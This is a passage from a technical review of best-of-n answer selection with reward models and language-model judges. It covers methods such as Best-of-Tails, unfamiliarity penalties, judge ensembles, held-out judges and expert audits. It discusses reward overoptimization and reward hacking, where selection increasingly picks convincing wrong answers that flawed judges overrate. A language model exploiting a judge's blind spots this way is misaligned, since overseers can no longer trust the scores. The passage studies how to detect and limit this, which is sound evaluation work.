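For example, when n = 16, K = 4. If one prompt's five highest scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and a second prompt's are 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.55 and 0.54, κ is 1.84 for the first and 0.07 for the second. With κ₀ = 0.1, which Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, α is 1.95 for the first prompt and 1.43 for the second. On the first prompt, with λ = 0.1, the answer scoring 0.99 is only 1.2 times as likely to be the output as the one scoring 0.80, whereas exponential weights would make it 6.7 times as likely.

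Hsu and colleagues call the first prompt "heavy-tailed", meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. In the earlier discussion of error distributions, the term meant that the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. If a judge wildly overrates one answer in a thousand and gives the rest middling scores, it has the dangerous kind of error, but few answers score near the maximum. The method therefore treats the tail as light and strongly favours the top scores. On an easy question where most answers are right and score close to 1, the method favours the top scores less strongly.

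A more basic difficulty is that κ depends on the scale of the judge's scores, while best-of-n uses only their ranking. Replacing every score r with 1 − (1 − r)² doubles κ but changes neither the winner nor the turning point. Setting κ₀ to the median cancels a doubling that affects all prompts alike, so the method depends on how prompts compare with one another on a particular judge's scale. It cannot measure where selection becomes harmful for any one prompt.

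The theoretical argument for the method doesn't connect κ to the judge's errors either. It compares selection rules by their expected gain in score minus a penalty. The penalty is the judge's typical error, ε, multiplied by a factor that measures how far the rule moves the output from the model's ordinary answers. The scores determine the gain and the factor, but ε is an unknown constant.

The calculation for heavy tails is also wrong, because it keeps two terms of a series and drops later ones that are just as large. At λ = 0.1, the approximation gives a factor of 1 + 25/κ for exponential weights, but the correct value is about 1 + 1.1/κ. This error makes the cautious straight-line rule appear to win once ε exceeds 2% of the score range, when ε actually has to exceed half the range, which would mean the judge was very bad.

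The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Hsu and colleagues tested three small language models with four reward models on GSM8K, on competition problems from MATH, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions, with n up to 1,024. In their plots, ordinary best-of-n often gains accuracy and then loses it as n grows. The straight-line rule avoids the loss but stops improving early. Best-of-Tails generally matches the better of the two, and it beats both on MATH when a Mistral model is paired with a Gemma reward model. A further test on open-ended requests used another reward model's scores as the truth, so it could not detect errors that the two reward models shared.

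The method's warnings track real error only if judges overrate answers most on the prompts where many scores crowd near the maximum. That is plausible for a judge that gives top marks to anything fluent, and the results suggest that it held often enough in these tests. Nobody can tell from κ whether it holds for another judge, because that depends on the answers' true quality. The estimate of κ is also noisy. At n = 50, it rests on seven scores and has a standard error of nearly 40%, and Hsu and colleagues warn against relying on it at smaller n. They add that scores that form several separate clusters can distort it. A group of convincing errors scored above the correct answers would produce that pattern.

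### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, assume instead that a reward model makes its worst errors on answers unlike its usual inputs. A larger n produces more of these answers, and some of them get very high scores. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score.

To measure unfamiliarity, they take the internal features that the reward model computes in its first ten layers, and train a second, smaller network to predict them. The training data are ordinary answers that the language model itself produced, with no labels of right or wrong. The second network learns to predict the features of typical answers well and should do badly on unusual ones. If T(a) denotes the reward model's features for answer a and P(a) the prediction, the system selects the answer with the highest

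r(a) − λ‖P(a) − T(a)‖²

This method is called "caution" because it reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations that a similar network predicts badly. Caution requires only two extra network passes per answer, which can run in parallel with the scoring.

The tests used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with n from 1 to 512. The prediction network was trained only on the GSM8K training set, so the table's other two test sets, MATH-500 and the mixed reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, were new to it. Each cell gives the highest accuracy across all values of n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

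| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline, and accuracy at n = 512 was almost 10 points higher than with the reward model alone. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy improves steadily with n, but in their own results, accuracy at n = 512 is 1.5 points below its peak. So the method can make the decline smaller, but accuracy can still fall once n is large enough.

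On the two harder sets, the penalty did better without the reward model. The penalty alone selects whichever answer looks most ordinary, regardless of its quality. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward model back halved accuracy at n = 512. This suggests that the reward model was very poor, which makes the results weaker evidence that the penalty would help a good one.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. The GSM8K instructions asked for the final number after a special marker, but the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that left it out. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer without the marker first among 1,000, and the caution penalty moved it to 996th. A correct answer in the requested format went from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easy problems, where most answers contain the right number, the penalty at least filters out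 badly formatted ones. A simple format check would filter out some of the same answers, but it would not catch errors in reasoning.

The strength of the penalty also matters. On GSM8K at n = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8, where 0 means the reward model alone and 1 the penalty alone. On the harder sets, a weight of 1 was the best setting in the table. Without labels to tune the weight for each task, a team would have to guess.

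Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, the gap in quality between the answer caution picks and the best candidate shrinks as n grows, when measured as a fraction of the best candidate's quality. The proof represents answers as points in a space with a few typical directions and many atypical ones, and assumes that all of the reward model's error lies along the atypical directions. Under this assumption, unfamiliarity and error are nearly the same thing, so penalizing unfamiliarity removes the error.

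The assumption fails when a convincing error looks typical. Suppose a problem mentions 50 birds seen over two days, and the model often misreads this as 50 birds on each day. The resulting solution has the usual length and steps, with the final number in the right place. The prediction network was trained on the model's ordinary answers, including many with this kind of mistake, so it predicts the solution's features well. If the reward model scores the solution highly, caution leaves it at the top.

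In the running example, if all of the convincing errors look typical, the penalty does not stop them. If caution pushes nine out of ten of them to the bottom of the ranking and leaves the order otherwise unchanged, this has the same effect as making them ten times rarer. Accuracy at n = 256 recovers to 88%, but the best n rises only to 18. Caution could therefore greatly reduce the accuracy lost to a badly chosen n without making a large n the right choice.

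The penalty tracks real error only if the answers that the judge overrates are the ones that the network predicts badly. A more accurate network isn't necessarily better. One that matched the reward model's features more closely scored 80.2% on GSM8K at n = 512, while a simpler one scored 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the closer match extended to unusual answers, which then weren't penalized. A team can't confirm that the penalty tracks real error by studying the penalties themselves, because they depend only on the answers, as the scores do, and so stay the same when q changes to q + h.

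Caution also depends on correct answers looking reasonably ordinary, which becomes less likely as problems get harder. One reason to draw hundreds of samples is to find a solution that the model produces once in a thousand attempts, and that solution may well use an approach the prediction network has hardly ever seen. Caution would lower its score along with the scores of answers the reward model overrates.

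## Disagreement between judges as a warning

A second judge can expose errors that the first judge misses. If the first judge picks better answers as n grows, another competent judge should usually score those answers higher too, but its scores may start to fall if the first judge has begun to pick convincing errors. This check works only if the two judges make different mistakes, because comparing their scores can't reveal an error they both make.

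### Scoring the winners with a held-out judge

A held-out judge scores winners but takes no part in selecting them. A team can use one as follows:

1. Draw 256 candidates for each of several hundred prompts, and score them all with the selecting judge.
2. For each prompt, find the winner among the first candidate alone, the first 2, the first 4, and so on up to 256.
3. Have the held-out judge score these winners.
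4. Average its scores over the prompts at each n, and look for the n at which the average stops rising.

The held-out judge only has to score the winning answers. Each time n doubles, there is a 50% chance that one of the new candidates replaces the old winner. Going from 1 to 256 candidates takes eight doublings, which add four new winners on average, so the held-out judge scores about five answers per prompt instead of 256. It can therefore be a judge that is too slow or expensive to use for selection.

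In the running example, 30% of answers are correct and 0.5% are convincing errors. Suppose a held-out judge approves every correct answer and rejects every plain error and half of the convincing ones. The table compares it with a held-out judge that, like the selecting judge, rejects none of the convincing errors.

| n | Winner is correct | Approval by a judge that catches half | Approval by a judge that catches none |
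| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50.7% | 51.2% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 74.7% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| 12 | 92.9% | 95.8% | 98.7% |
| 14 | 92.6% | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 86.3% | 100% |
| 256 | 27.7% | 63.9% | 100% |

The first held-out judge rejects a convincing error on 2.9% of prompts at n = 12, 14% at n = 64 and 36% at n = 256. Its approval rate peaks at n = 14, slightly after the true turning point at n = 12, because it catches only half of the convincing errors. If it caught one in ten, its approval rate would peak at n = 18. A held-out judge can therefore miss most convincing errors and its approval rate can still peak near the right n, though it will understate how much accuracy falls at larger n.

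The second held-out judge approves every convincing error, so its approval rate rises to 100%, just as it would if the selecting judge made no such errors.

Even with a good held-out judge, the peak is hard to locate exactly. Between n = 12 and n = 20, the first judge's approval stays between 95% and 96%, and with 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The trial would clearly show that n = 64 is worse than n = 14, but not whether n = 12 or n = 20 is better.

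### A falling score tells more than a widening gap

The gap between the two judges' scores grows with n even when selection works well, so a growing gap does not by itself show that selection is failing. A candidate wins partly because it is good and partly because the selecting judge happened to overrate it, and an independent judge is no more likely to overrate that candidate than any other.

Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and each judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of the winner's score from the selecting judge is then quality and half is error. As n rises from 4 to 64, the average of that score rises from 1.46 to 3.31. The held-out judge's average score for the winner equals the winner's average true quality, which rises from 0.73 to 1.66. The average gap between the judges also grows from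 0.73 to 1.66, even though the winners are getting better.

A narrow gap can be just as misleading. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the held-out judge repeats half of the selecting judge's overrating. At n = 64, this shrinks the gap from 1.66 to 0.83. The winners are as good as before, but the held-out judge now overstates their quality by 0.83.

A falling held-out score is a stronger warning. Errors that the held-out judge makes independently of the selecting judge don't build up as n grows, because selection doesn't favour the answers it overrates by such errors. If the score falls, either the winners have become worse or they have become the kind of answer the held-out judge underrates.

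A weak held-out judge may underrate good answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because some of their wrong answers matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. If a larger n produces winners that a held-out judge can't recognize as correct, the judge's scores could level off or fall too early.

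Two held-out judges can also contradict each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When the correlation is negative, winners that score worse with one judge may well score better with the other, and a team using only one judge would not know that the two disagreed about the trend.

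### Shared and individual error

The amount of disagreement within a panel reflects only part of its error. Let c be the error that all the judges make on an answer, and u_j the additional error of judge j. If these parts are independent and average zero, and there are J judges whose individual errors have equal variance, Afrin and Shihab show that

variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

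expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores around their average, after correcting for each judge's general leniency or harshness. Averaging over more judges reduces the error specific to each judge. The error they share remains, and it does not add to disagreement.

Suppose two panels each have four judges, and every judge has an error variance of 0.10. In the first panel, 0.09 of that variance is shared, so the average score has an error variance of 0.0925 and disagreement is 0.0075. In the second panel, none of it is shared. Disagreement is ten times as high, at 0.075, but the average score has an error variance of only 0.025. A team that chose the panel with less disagreement would get much less accurate scores.

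The same result is often more convenient in terms of ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. If each judge has error variance σ², the average of J judges has variance

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the errors of J judges each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ² divided by the effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). This is how many independent judges would give an equally accurate average. Eight judges with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent judges, and adding more such judges can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ = 2. Calculating ρ requires some measure of true quality, because good judges' scores correlate even when their errors don't.

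Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how far best-of-n search can exploit the remaining error. Under the same Gaussian-tail assumption as their bound on lost quality, the panel overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is again the variance, apart from any general leniency. With σ = 0.2 and n = 64, this limit is 0.58 for one judge, 0.43 for the eight correlated judges and 0.20 for eight independent ones.

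The bound depends on v log n, so a more accurate panel allows many more samples for the same maximum overstatement. The bound is the same for one judge at n = 16, the eight correlated judges at n = 138, and eight independent judges at about n = 4 billion. Correlation therefore removes nearly all of the extra samples that eight independent judges would allow.

Rare convincing errors can exceed the bound because they violate its assumption about tails. In the running example, suppose the judge overrates convincing errors by 1 and scores everything else accurately. The variance of its error is only 0.005, so the formula limits the overstatement to about 0.24 at n = 256. But 72% of winners are then convincing errors, so the true overstatement is about 0.72. A small error variance, or a large effective number of judges, is therefore not evidence that a large n is safe.

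### What ensembles have achieved

The first experiments with panels in best-of-n looked very promising. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which a large reward model supplies the "true" scores. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

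The experiment used values of n up to 12,500. When a quarter of the training comparisons were deliberately mislabelled, selection by the average score eventually made the chosen answers worse as n grew. Selection by the lowest score or with the disagreement penalty showed no decline, with or without the mislabelling. These two rules lower the score of an answer that only some of the judges overrate. The judges in this experiment made many errors that they did not all share, because random mislabelling affects each training run somewhat differently.

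Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues compared panels of reward models whose members differed from the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, with panels whose members differed only in the final stage. Afrin and Shihab report that the first kind worked better. But even those panels did not eliminate reward hacking, because every member rewarded some of the same faults.

Disagreement was also an unreliable warning in training. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) tracked it while training a language model to score well with a reward model. On a summarization task, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily as the training score moved away from the "true" score, and using five reward models did not help.

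A more recent test measured correctness directly instead of using a larger reward model's scores. Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible panels from five reward models and had each panel select from up to 32 answers that a small language model gave to each GSM8K problem. On the 120 test problems at n = 32, the full panel selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The full panel's scores also overstated the quality of the selected answers less.

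The full panel still missed most of the available correct answers. About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates, but choosing the candidate with the highest average score found one on only 10%. Using each candidate's lowest score, penalizing disagreement or weighting the judges by their error correlations gave 11%, a difference too small to be meaningful in a test of this size. The model that generated the candidates was right on only about 3% of its attempts, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

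A panel of judges can make the winner's score more accurate without making the winner much better. In a separate comparison that measured quality with a held-out reward model, increasing the number of judges from one to four reduced the overstatement of the winner's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 on a standardized scale. The quality gap between the winner and the best candidate shrank only from 1.80 to 1.62. The four judges came from three model families and were equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges.

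### How often judges are wrong together

Language models from different companies share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones.

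The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, given their error rates and the difficulty of the items, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% under independence.

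Some of these apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, they were equivalent to 2.0.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little in Kohli's tests. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best model from each family provided the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges, which was less than the full panel of nine provided. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

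Better models may share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues analyzed the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. A stronger held-out judge recognizes more correct answers, but it may also share more of the selecting judge's mistakes.

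Correlations between pairs of judges can also fail to show how often the whole panel is wrong. Suppose each of three judges errs on half of all answers, and each pair errs independently, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If all three err independently, they are all wrong on 12.5% of answers. If the third errs exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong on 25% of answers. If the third errs exactly when only one of the others does, they are never all wrong.

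*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this limitation for any group of three or more models and finds it in real data. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, missed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all of them would miss 2.3%. Seventeen questions is a small sample, and errors in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

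Question format also mattered. When Chen gave models 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. These tests measured how models answer questions, not how they judge answers, but a model that would make a mistake itself seems likely to overlook it in another model's answer.

The most direct evidence on best-of-n comes from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, in which eight language-model judges marked candidate answers for MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. A held-out judge drawn at random from the eight would reject such an answer at most a quarter of the time. Best-of-n makes this worse because these are the wrong answers it is most likely to select.

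Panels of people may be more independent, but the evidence is thin. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentence pairs, and pairs from two similar datasets, are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, compared with between 2.2 and 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison is biased towards people because the correct label is whatever most of the human raters chose, so a mistake that most of them make counts as the right answer. The human labels were also drawn at random from a common pool, so they cannot show whether particular raters tend to err together. The estimate therefore has little bearing on a panel of specialists who check long proofs and may all have learned the same mistaken rule.

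### Asking the judges again

If one verdict is unreliable, a team can ask for several and take the majority. This helps when a typical wrong answer fools only a minority of judges, but makes things worse when it fools most of them. Suppose each check uses a judge chosen at random from a pool of eight. A wrong answer that fools six of the eight has a 75% chance of passing a single check and a 95% chance of passing a majority vote of nine checks. For a wrong answer that fools only two, the chance falls from 25% to 5%.

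Repeated judging also raises the acceptance rate of correct answers, so voting isn't necessarily harmful just because it accepts more wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the exact condition for harm when a system picks at random among accepted candidates. At large n, repeated judging reduces accuracy on a task if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

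Additional checks improved accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but not on MATH-500. On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Final accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, depending on n. On GPQA, nine checks cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points at n = 4 and by 4.8 points at n = 64. A team without labels cannot tell whether additional checks are helping, because it does not know which of the accepted answers are wrong.

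### Inferring error rates from agreement

We can sometimes estimate judges' error rates without labels. Two judges who err independently will agree often only if both are usually right or both are usually wrong. Dawid and Skene turned this idea into a general method in 1979. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates against it. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

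With three judges, the calculation is short. Suppose judge i is right with probability αᵢ, whether the answer is correct or wrong, and let a₁₂ be the share of answers on which judges 1 and 2 agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a₁₂ = α₁α₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂), which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2α₁ − 1)(2α₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give similar equations, and combining all three yields

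(2α₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1)

For example, if judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%, then judges 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the method also requires assuming that most judges are better than chance.

Shared errors invalidate the calculation. Suppose all three judges are wrong together on 10% of answers, and on the rest each is right 90% of the time, independently. Each judge's true accuracy is 81%, but every pair agrees on 83.8% of answers, which gives an accuracy of 91% under the formula. If half of the answers are correct, the formula also implies that a unanimous verdict is wrong about 0.1% of the time, when the true rate is 13%.

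The agreement data would not reveal this mistake, because three judges who erred independently and were each right 91% of the time would agree in pairs, and be unanimous, exactly as often as these judges.

Shared errors can make the method rate the worse judges higher. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are copies that are 70% accurate, and judge 3 is independent and 90% accurate. The copies always agree, and each agrees with judge 3 on 66% of answers. The formula then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and judge 3's at 66%. Real judges are rarely exact copies, but correlated ones distort the result in the same direction. On Kohli's sentence pairs, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote.

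Methods based on agreement can still be useful for selecting answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines reward models and language-model judges. Weaver discards the least reliable ones, converts the others' scores to accept or reject, and finds the error rates that best explain how often each pair agrees. It assumes that the judges err independently given whether the answer is correct. It estimates the overall share of correct answers from labels on 1% of the test questions.

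Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy across several reasoning and mathematics tasks with answers from Llama 3.3 70B, well above a majority vote among the answers. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined the scores they released and found that the benefit depended on the task. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by individual judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call. A combined score can therefore select better than individual judges on one task and worse on another, and labels were needed to find out which.

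*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that judges err independently and tries to model their shared errors. It looks for hidden factors that move many judges' scores together, and separates these from links between particular judges. It assumes that the factor behind the strongest shared variation is true quality and that the others are biases, such as a common preference for long answers. One version then weights the judges by how strongly their scores follow the quality factor. A second version, for accept-or-reject verdicts and preferences, sorts answers into hidden groups.

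CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets in which judges gave numerical scores. On five of the six datasets of classifications and preferences, one of its two versions was the most accurate method, but the better version varied by dataset. On a set of preferences between Reddit replies, the first version was right 54% of the time, the second 70%, and a majority vote 63%. Choosing between the versions on a new task would require labels. In Afrin and Shihab's best-of-n test on GSM8K, the first version did no better than the plain average.

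CARE corrected some of the judges' mistakes in a test with empty responses. The judges, models with up to 14 billion parameters, saw the right answer alongside a response that contained no answer. When the response was just the words "Thought process:", the majority vote accepted it 67% of the time, and CARE never did. CARE also always rejected a lone semicolon, but it still accepted each of the four other empty responses between 37% and 50% of the time.

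The assumption that quality causes the strongest shared variation is plausible for a mixture of ordinary answers, where good and bad ones differ a great deal. It is less plausible among the winners at large n, which have all scored well and may differ more in length or style than in correctness. And if every judge scores convincing errors the same as correct answers, as in the running example, CARE has no separate factor to find. Where the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the quality factor.

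## Held-out expert audits: what to check and how much

When judges share errors, their scores can look fine and they can agree with one another while the selected answers get worse. Experts can detect this directly by checking some of those answers. Each verdict may take hours, so a team should first work out which answers the experts need to see and how many.

### Winners, not random candidates

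In the running example, testing the judge against expert grades of a random sample of candidates would waste most of the experts' time. Of 200 random candidates, about 139 would be plain errors, which the judge already ranks low, and on average one would be a convincing error. The chance that the sample contains no convincing errors is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%.

Suppose the experts check 20 winners at n = 64 instead. Convincing errors make up 27% of these winners, so the experts should find five or six. The chance that they find none is about 0.2%.

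Calibration, which converts the judge's scores into estimates of true quality, can also mislead a team if it relies on labels from random candidates. A simple version fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. In the running example, even with unlimited labels, the best such curve gives every answer in the top 30.5% a 98% chance of being correct, because it averages the convincing errors with the correct answers just below them. It therefore predicts 98% accuracy at n = 64, when the true accuracy is 73%. Such a curve can never reveal a turning point, because a higher score never lowers the prediction.

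*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) recommends testing a calibration on 50 to 200 fresh labels for each new way of producing answers, by comparing the average label with the average prediction. In the paper's data, a calibration fitted to one model's answers remained accurate for three other setups but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers that best-of-64 selects differ from single draws, so they need their own labels. In the running example, experts checking 50 winners at n = 64 would reject about 14, whereas the calibration predicts about one.

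A small audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If experts check 20 winners and find them all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The limit falls to 3% for 100 winners and 1% for 300. These limits apply only to the value of n used to select the audited winners.

### Who checks, and what they know

The experts need to know the subject well enough to see what the judge missed. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automatic grading of university-level proofs, recruited 48 evaluators with PhD-level training and gave them only problems from areas in which they had published. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. The work took more than 1,000 hours.

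Specialists also know which unstated assumptions their field accepts. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines an AI-written proof from First Proof, a series of tests using problems from mathematicians' own research. The proof contained a well-hidden fatal error. GPT-5.4 had trouble locating it and was liable to object instead to an assumption that specialists accept in that setting. An auditor who made the same objection would correctly reject this proof, but would also reject valid proofs that rely on the assumption.

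The experts should not know the judge's score, the value of n, or what other experts decided. An expert who knows that an answer beat 63 others may read it more charitably. *RMA* (2026), which describes a mathematical research agent, used a protocol that would largely suit a best-of-n audit. At least three experts assessed each problem independently, without knowing which system had written which solution, and saw the solutions in random order. They could decline problems outside their expertise. If an audit covers several values of n, the team can shuffle all the winners together and have the experts check each distinct answer once.

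The team also has to decide in advance what counts as an error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives two written standards that classify the same gap in a proof differently. Under the olympiad standard, a missing argument is a substantial error if it is needed and not routine, even when the strategy is clear. Under the standard for research-level solutions, the gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it. If experts apply different standards to winners at different n, accuracy could seem to change when only the grading has changed.

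An audit needs a separate verdict on correctness. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes referees who also weighed novelty, exposition and citations, and who could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. Such a rating is useful to a journal, but a team can't tell from it whether the judge picked a correct answer.

Some checks end without a clear verdict. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a confirmed error, an unresolved gap, an omission that a reader can fill in, and checking that didn't go deep enough to decide. Counting undecided answers as correct would overstate accuracy, and leaving them out could do the same if experts are most likely to be undecided about the hardest answers. Giving two figures is safer, one that counts the undecided answers as correct and one that counts them as wrong.

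Experts should see each answer in its original form. One reviewer in the Sienicki audit reported what looked like a serious error in a proof about quantum games. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was valid only for the altered formula, so the reviewers withdrew it.

Finally, the audit stays held out only if the experts' verdicts don't feed back into selection. If a team retrains the judge on the winners that experts rejected, the judge may stop making those mistakes, and its results will look better on the audited prompts than on new ones. If the experts decide which answers the team releases, they become part of the judge, and a larger n will also favour wrong answers that the experts miss.

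Using an audit to choose n biases the measured accuracy at that n upward. Suppose a team audits five values of n, each on 100 separate prompts, and true accuracy is 92% at all five. The best of the five results will average about 95%, because picking the highest result favors lucky samples. The team can still use those results to choose n, but it needs fresh prompts to measure accuracy at the n it chose.

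### How many verdicts

Suppose a team wants to know whether raising n from 12 to 24 does harm. In the running example, accuracy falls from 92.9% to 88.6%, a difference of 4.24 percentage points before rounding. A common target is 80% power, which means that the audit has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. With the usual 5% significance level, the required number of observations is roughly

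N = 7.85 × variance / difference²

The constant 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where the two numbers come from the significance level and the power.

The simplest design uses separate samples, with one set of prompts for n = 12 and another for n = 24. The variance of a right-or-wrong verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and the variances of the two samples add up:

N = 7.85 × (0.929 × 0.071 + 0.886 × 0.114) / 0.0424² ≈ 730

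The experts would have to check 730 winners for each n, or 1,460 in all.

Nested samples require far fewer expert verdicts. The team draws 24 candidates for each prompt and finds two winners, one among the first 12 and one among all 24. If both winners are the same answer, the difference in accuracy on that prompt is zero, whether or not the answer is correct. The experts therefore check both winners only on prompts where they differ.

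The comparison depends on how often the change spoils a correct result and how often it repairs a wrong one. In the running example:

- The change spoils a correct result when the first 12 candidates give a correct winner and the next 12 include a convincing error. The probability is 0.929 × (1 − 0.995¹²), or 5.42%.
- It repairs a wrong result when the first 12 are all plain errors and the next 12 give a correct winner. The probability is 0.695¹² × 0.929, or 1.18%.

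The difference between these figures is again 4.24 points. Their sum is approximately the variance, because every other prompt contributes zero. The number of prompts is therefore

N = 7.85 × (0.0542 + 0.0118) / 0.0424² ≈ 290

Doubling n changes the winner on about half of these prompts, or about 145. With two verdicts per prompt, the experts check about 290 answers instead of 1,460.

The same calculation for other pairs shows how much the cost depends on the question:

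| Comparison | Fall in accuracy | Verdicts, separate samples | Prompts, nested samples | Verdicts, nested samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n = 12 and n = 16 | 0.9 points | 27,000 | 2,700 | 1,400 |
| n = 12 and n = 24 | 4.2 points | 1,460 | 290 | 290 |
| n = 12 and n = 64 | 20.3 points | 100 | 42 | 70 |

A few dozen prompts are enough to show that n = 64 is far too large, but it takes thousands to show that n = 16 is worse than n = 12. That smaller difference hardly matters, because it is less than a point of accuracy. A sensible team sizes its audit to detect the smallest loss it cares about, not to find the exact peak.

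Nesting saves less when the two values of n are far apart, because the winner changes more often. Going from 12 candidates to 64 changes the winner on 81% of prompts. This share is known before any expert starts work, but the calculation also requires a rough estimate of how often a change spoils or repairs a result, which a small pilot can supply.

Checking only changed winners measures the difference in accuracy between the two values of n, but not the accuracy at either one. The old winners in these pairs are also atypical: in the running example, 97% of them are correct, compared with 88.6% of the winners that did not change, because convincing errors are hard to displace. To estimate accuracy at n = 12, the experts would also have to check a random sample of the unchanged winners, and the team would have to weight the two groups by size. Fifty extra verdicts would put the estimate within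 about five points.

Nested samples can cover more than two values of n. Comparing n = 8, 16, 32 and 64 takes at most 2.5 verdicts per prompt on average, one for the first winner and half a verdict for each doubling. With labels on enough candidates, a team can also calculate the whole curve, as the next section explains. A team that checks the results repeatedly while raising n needs a stricter test than this one.

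### What to report

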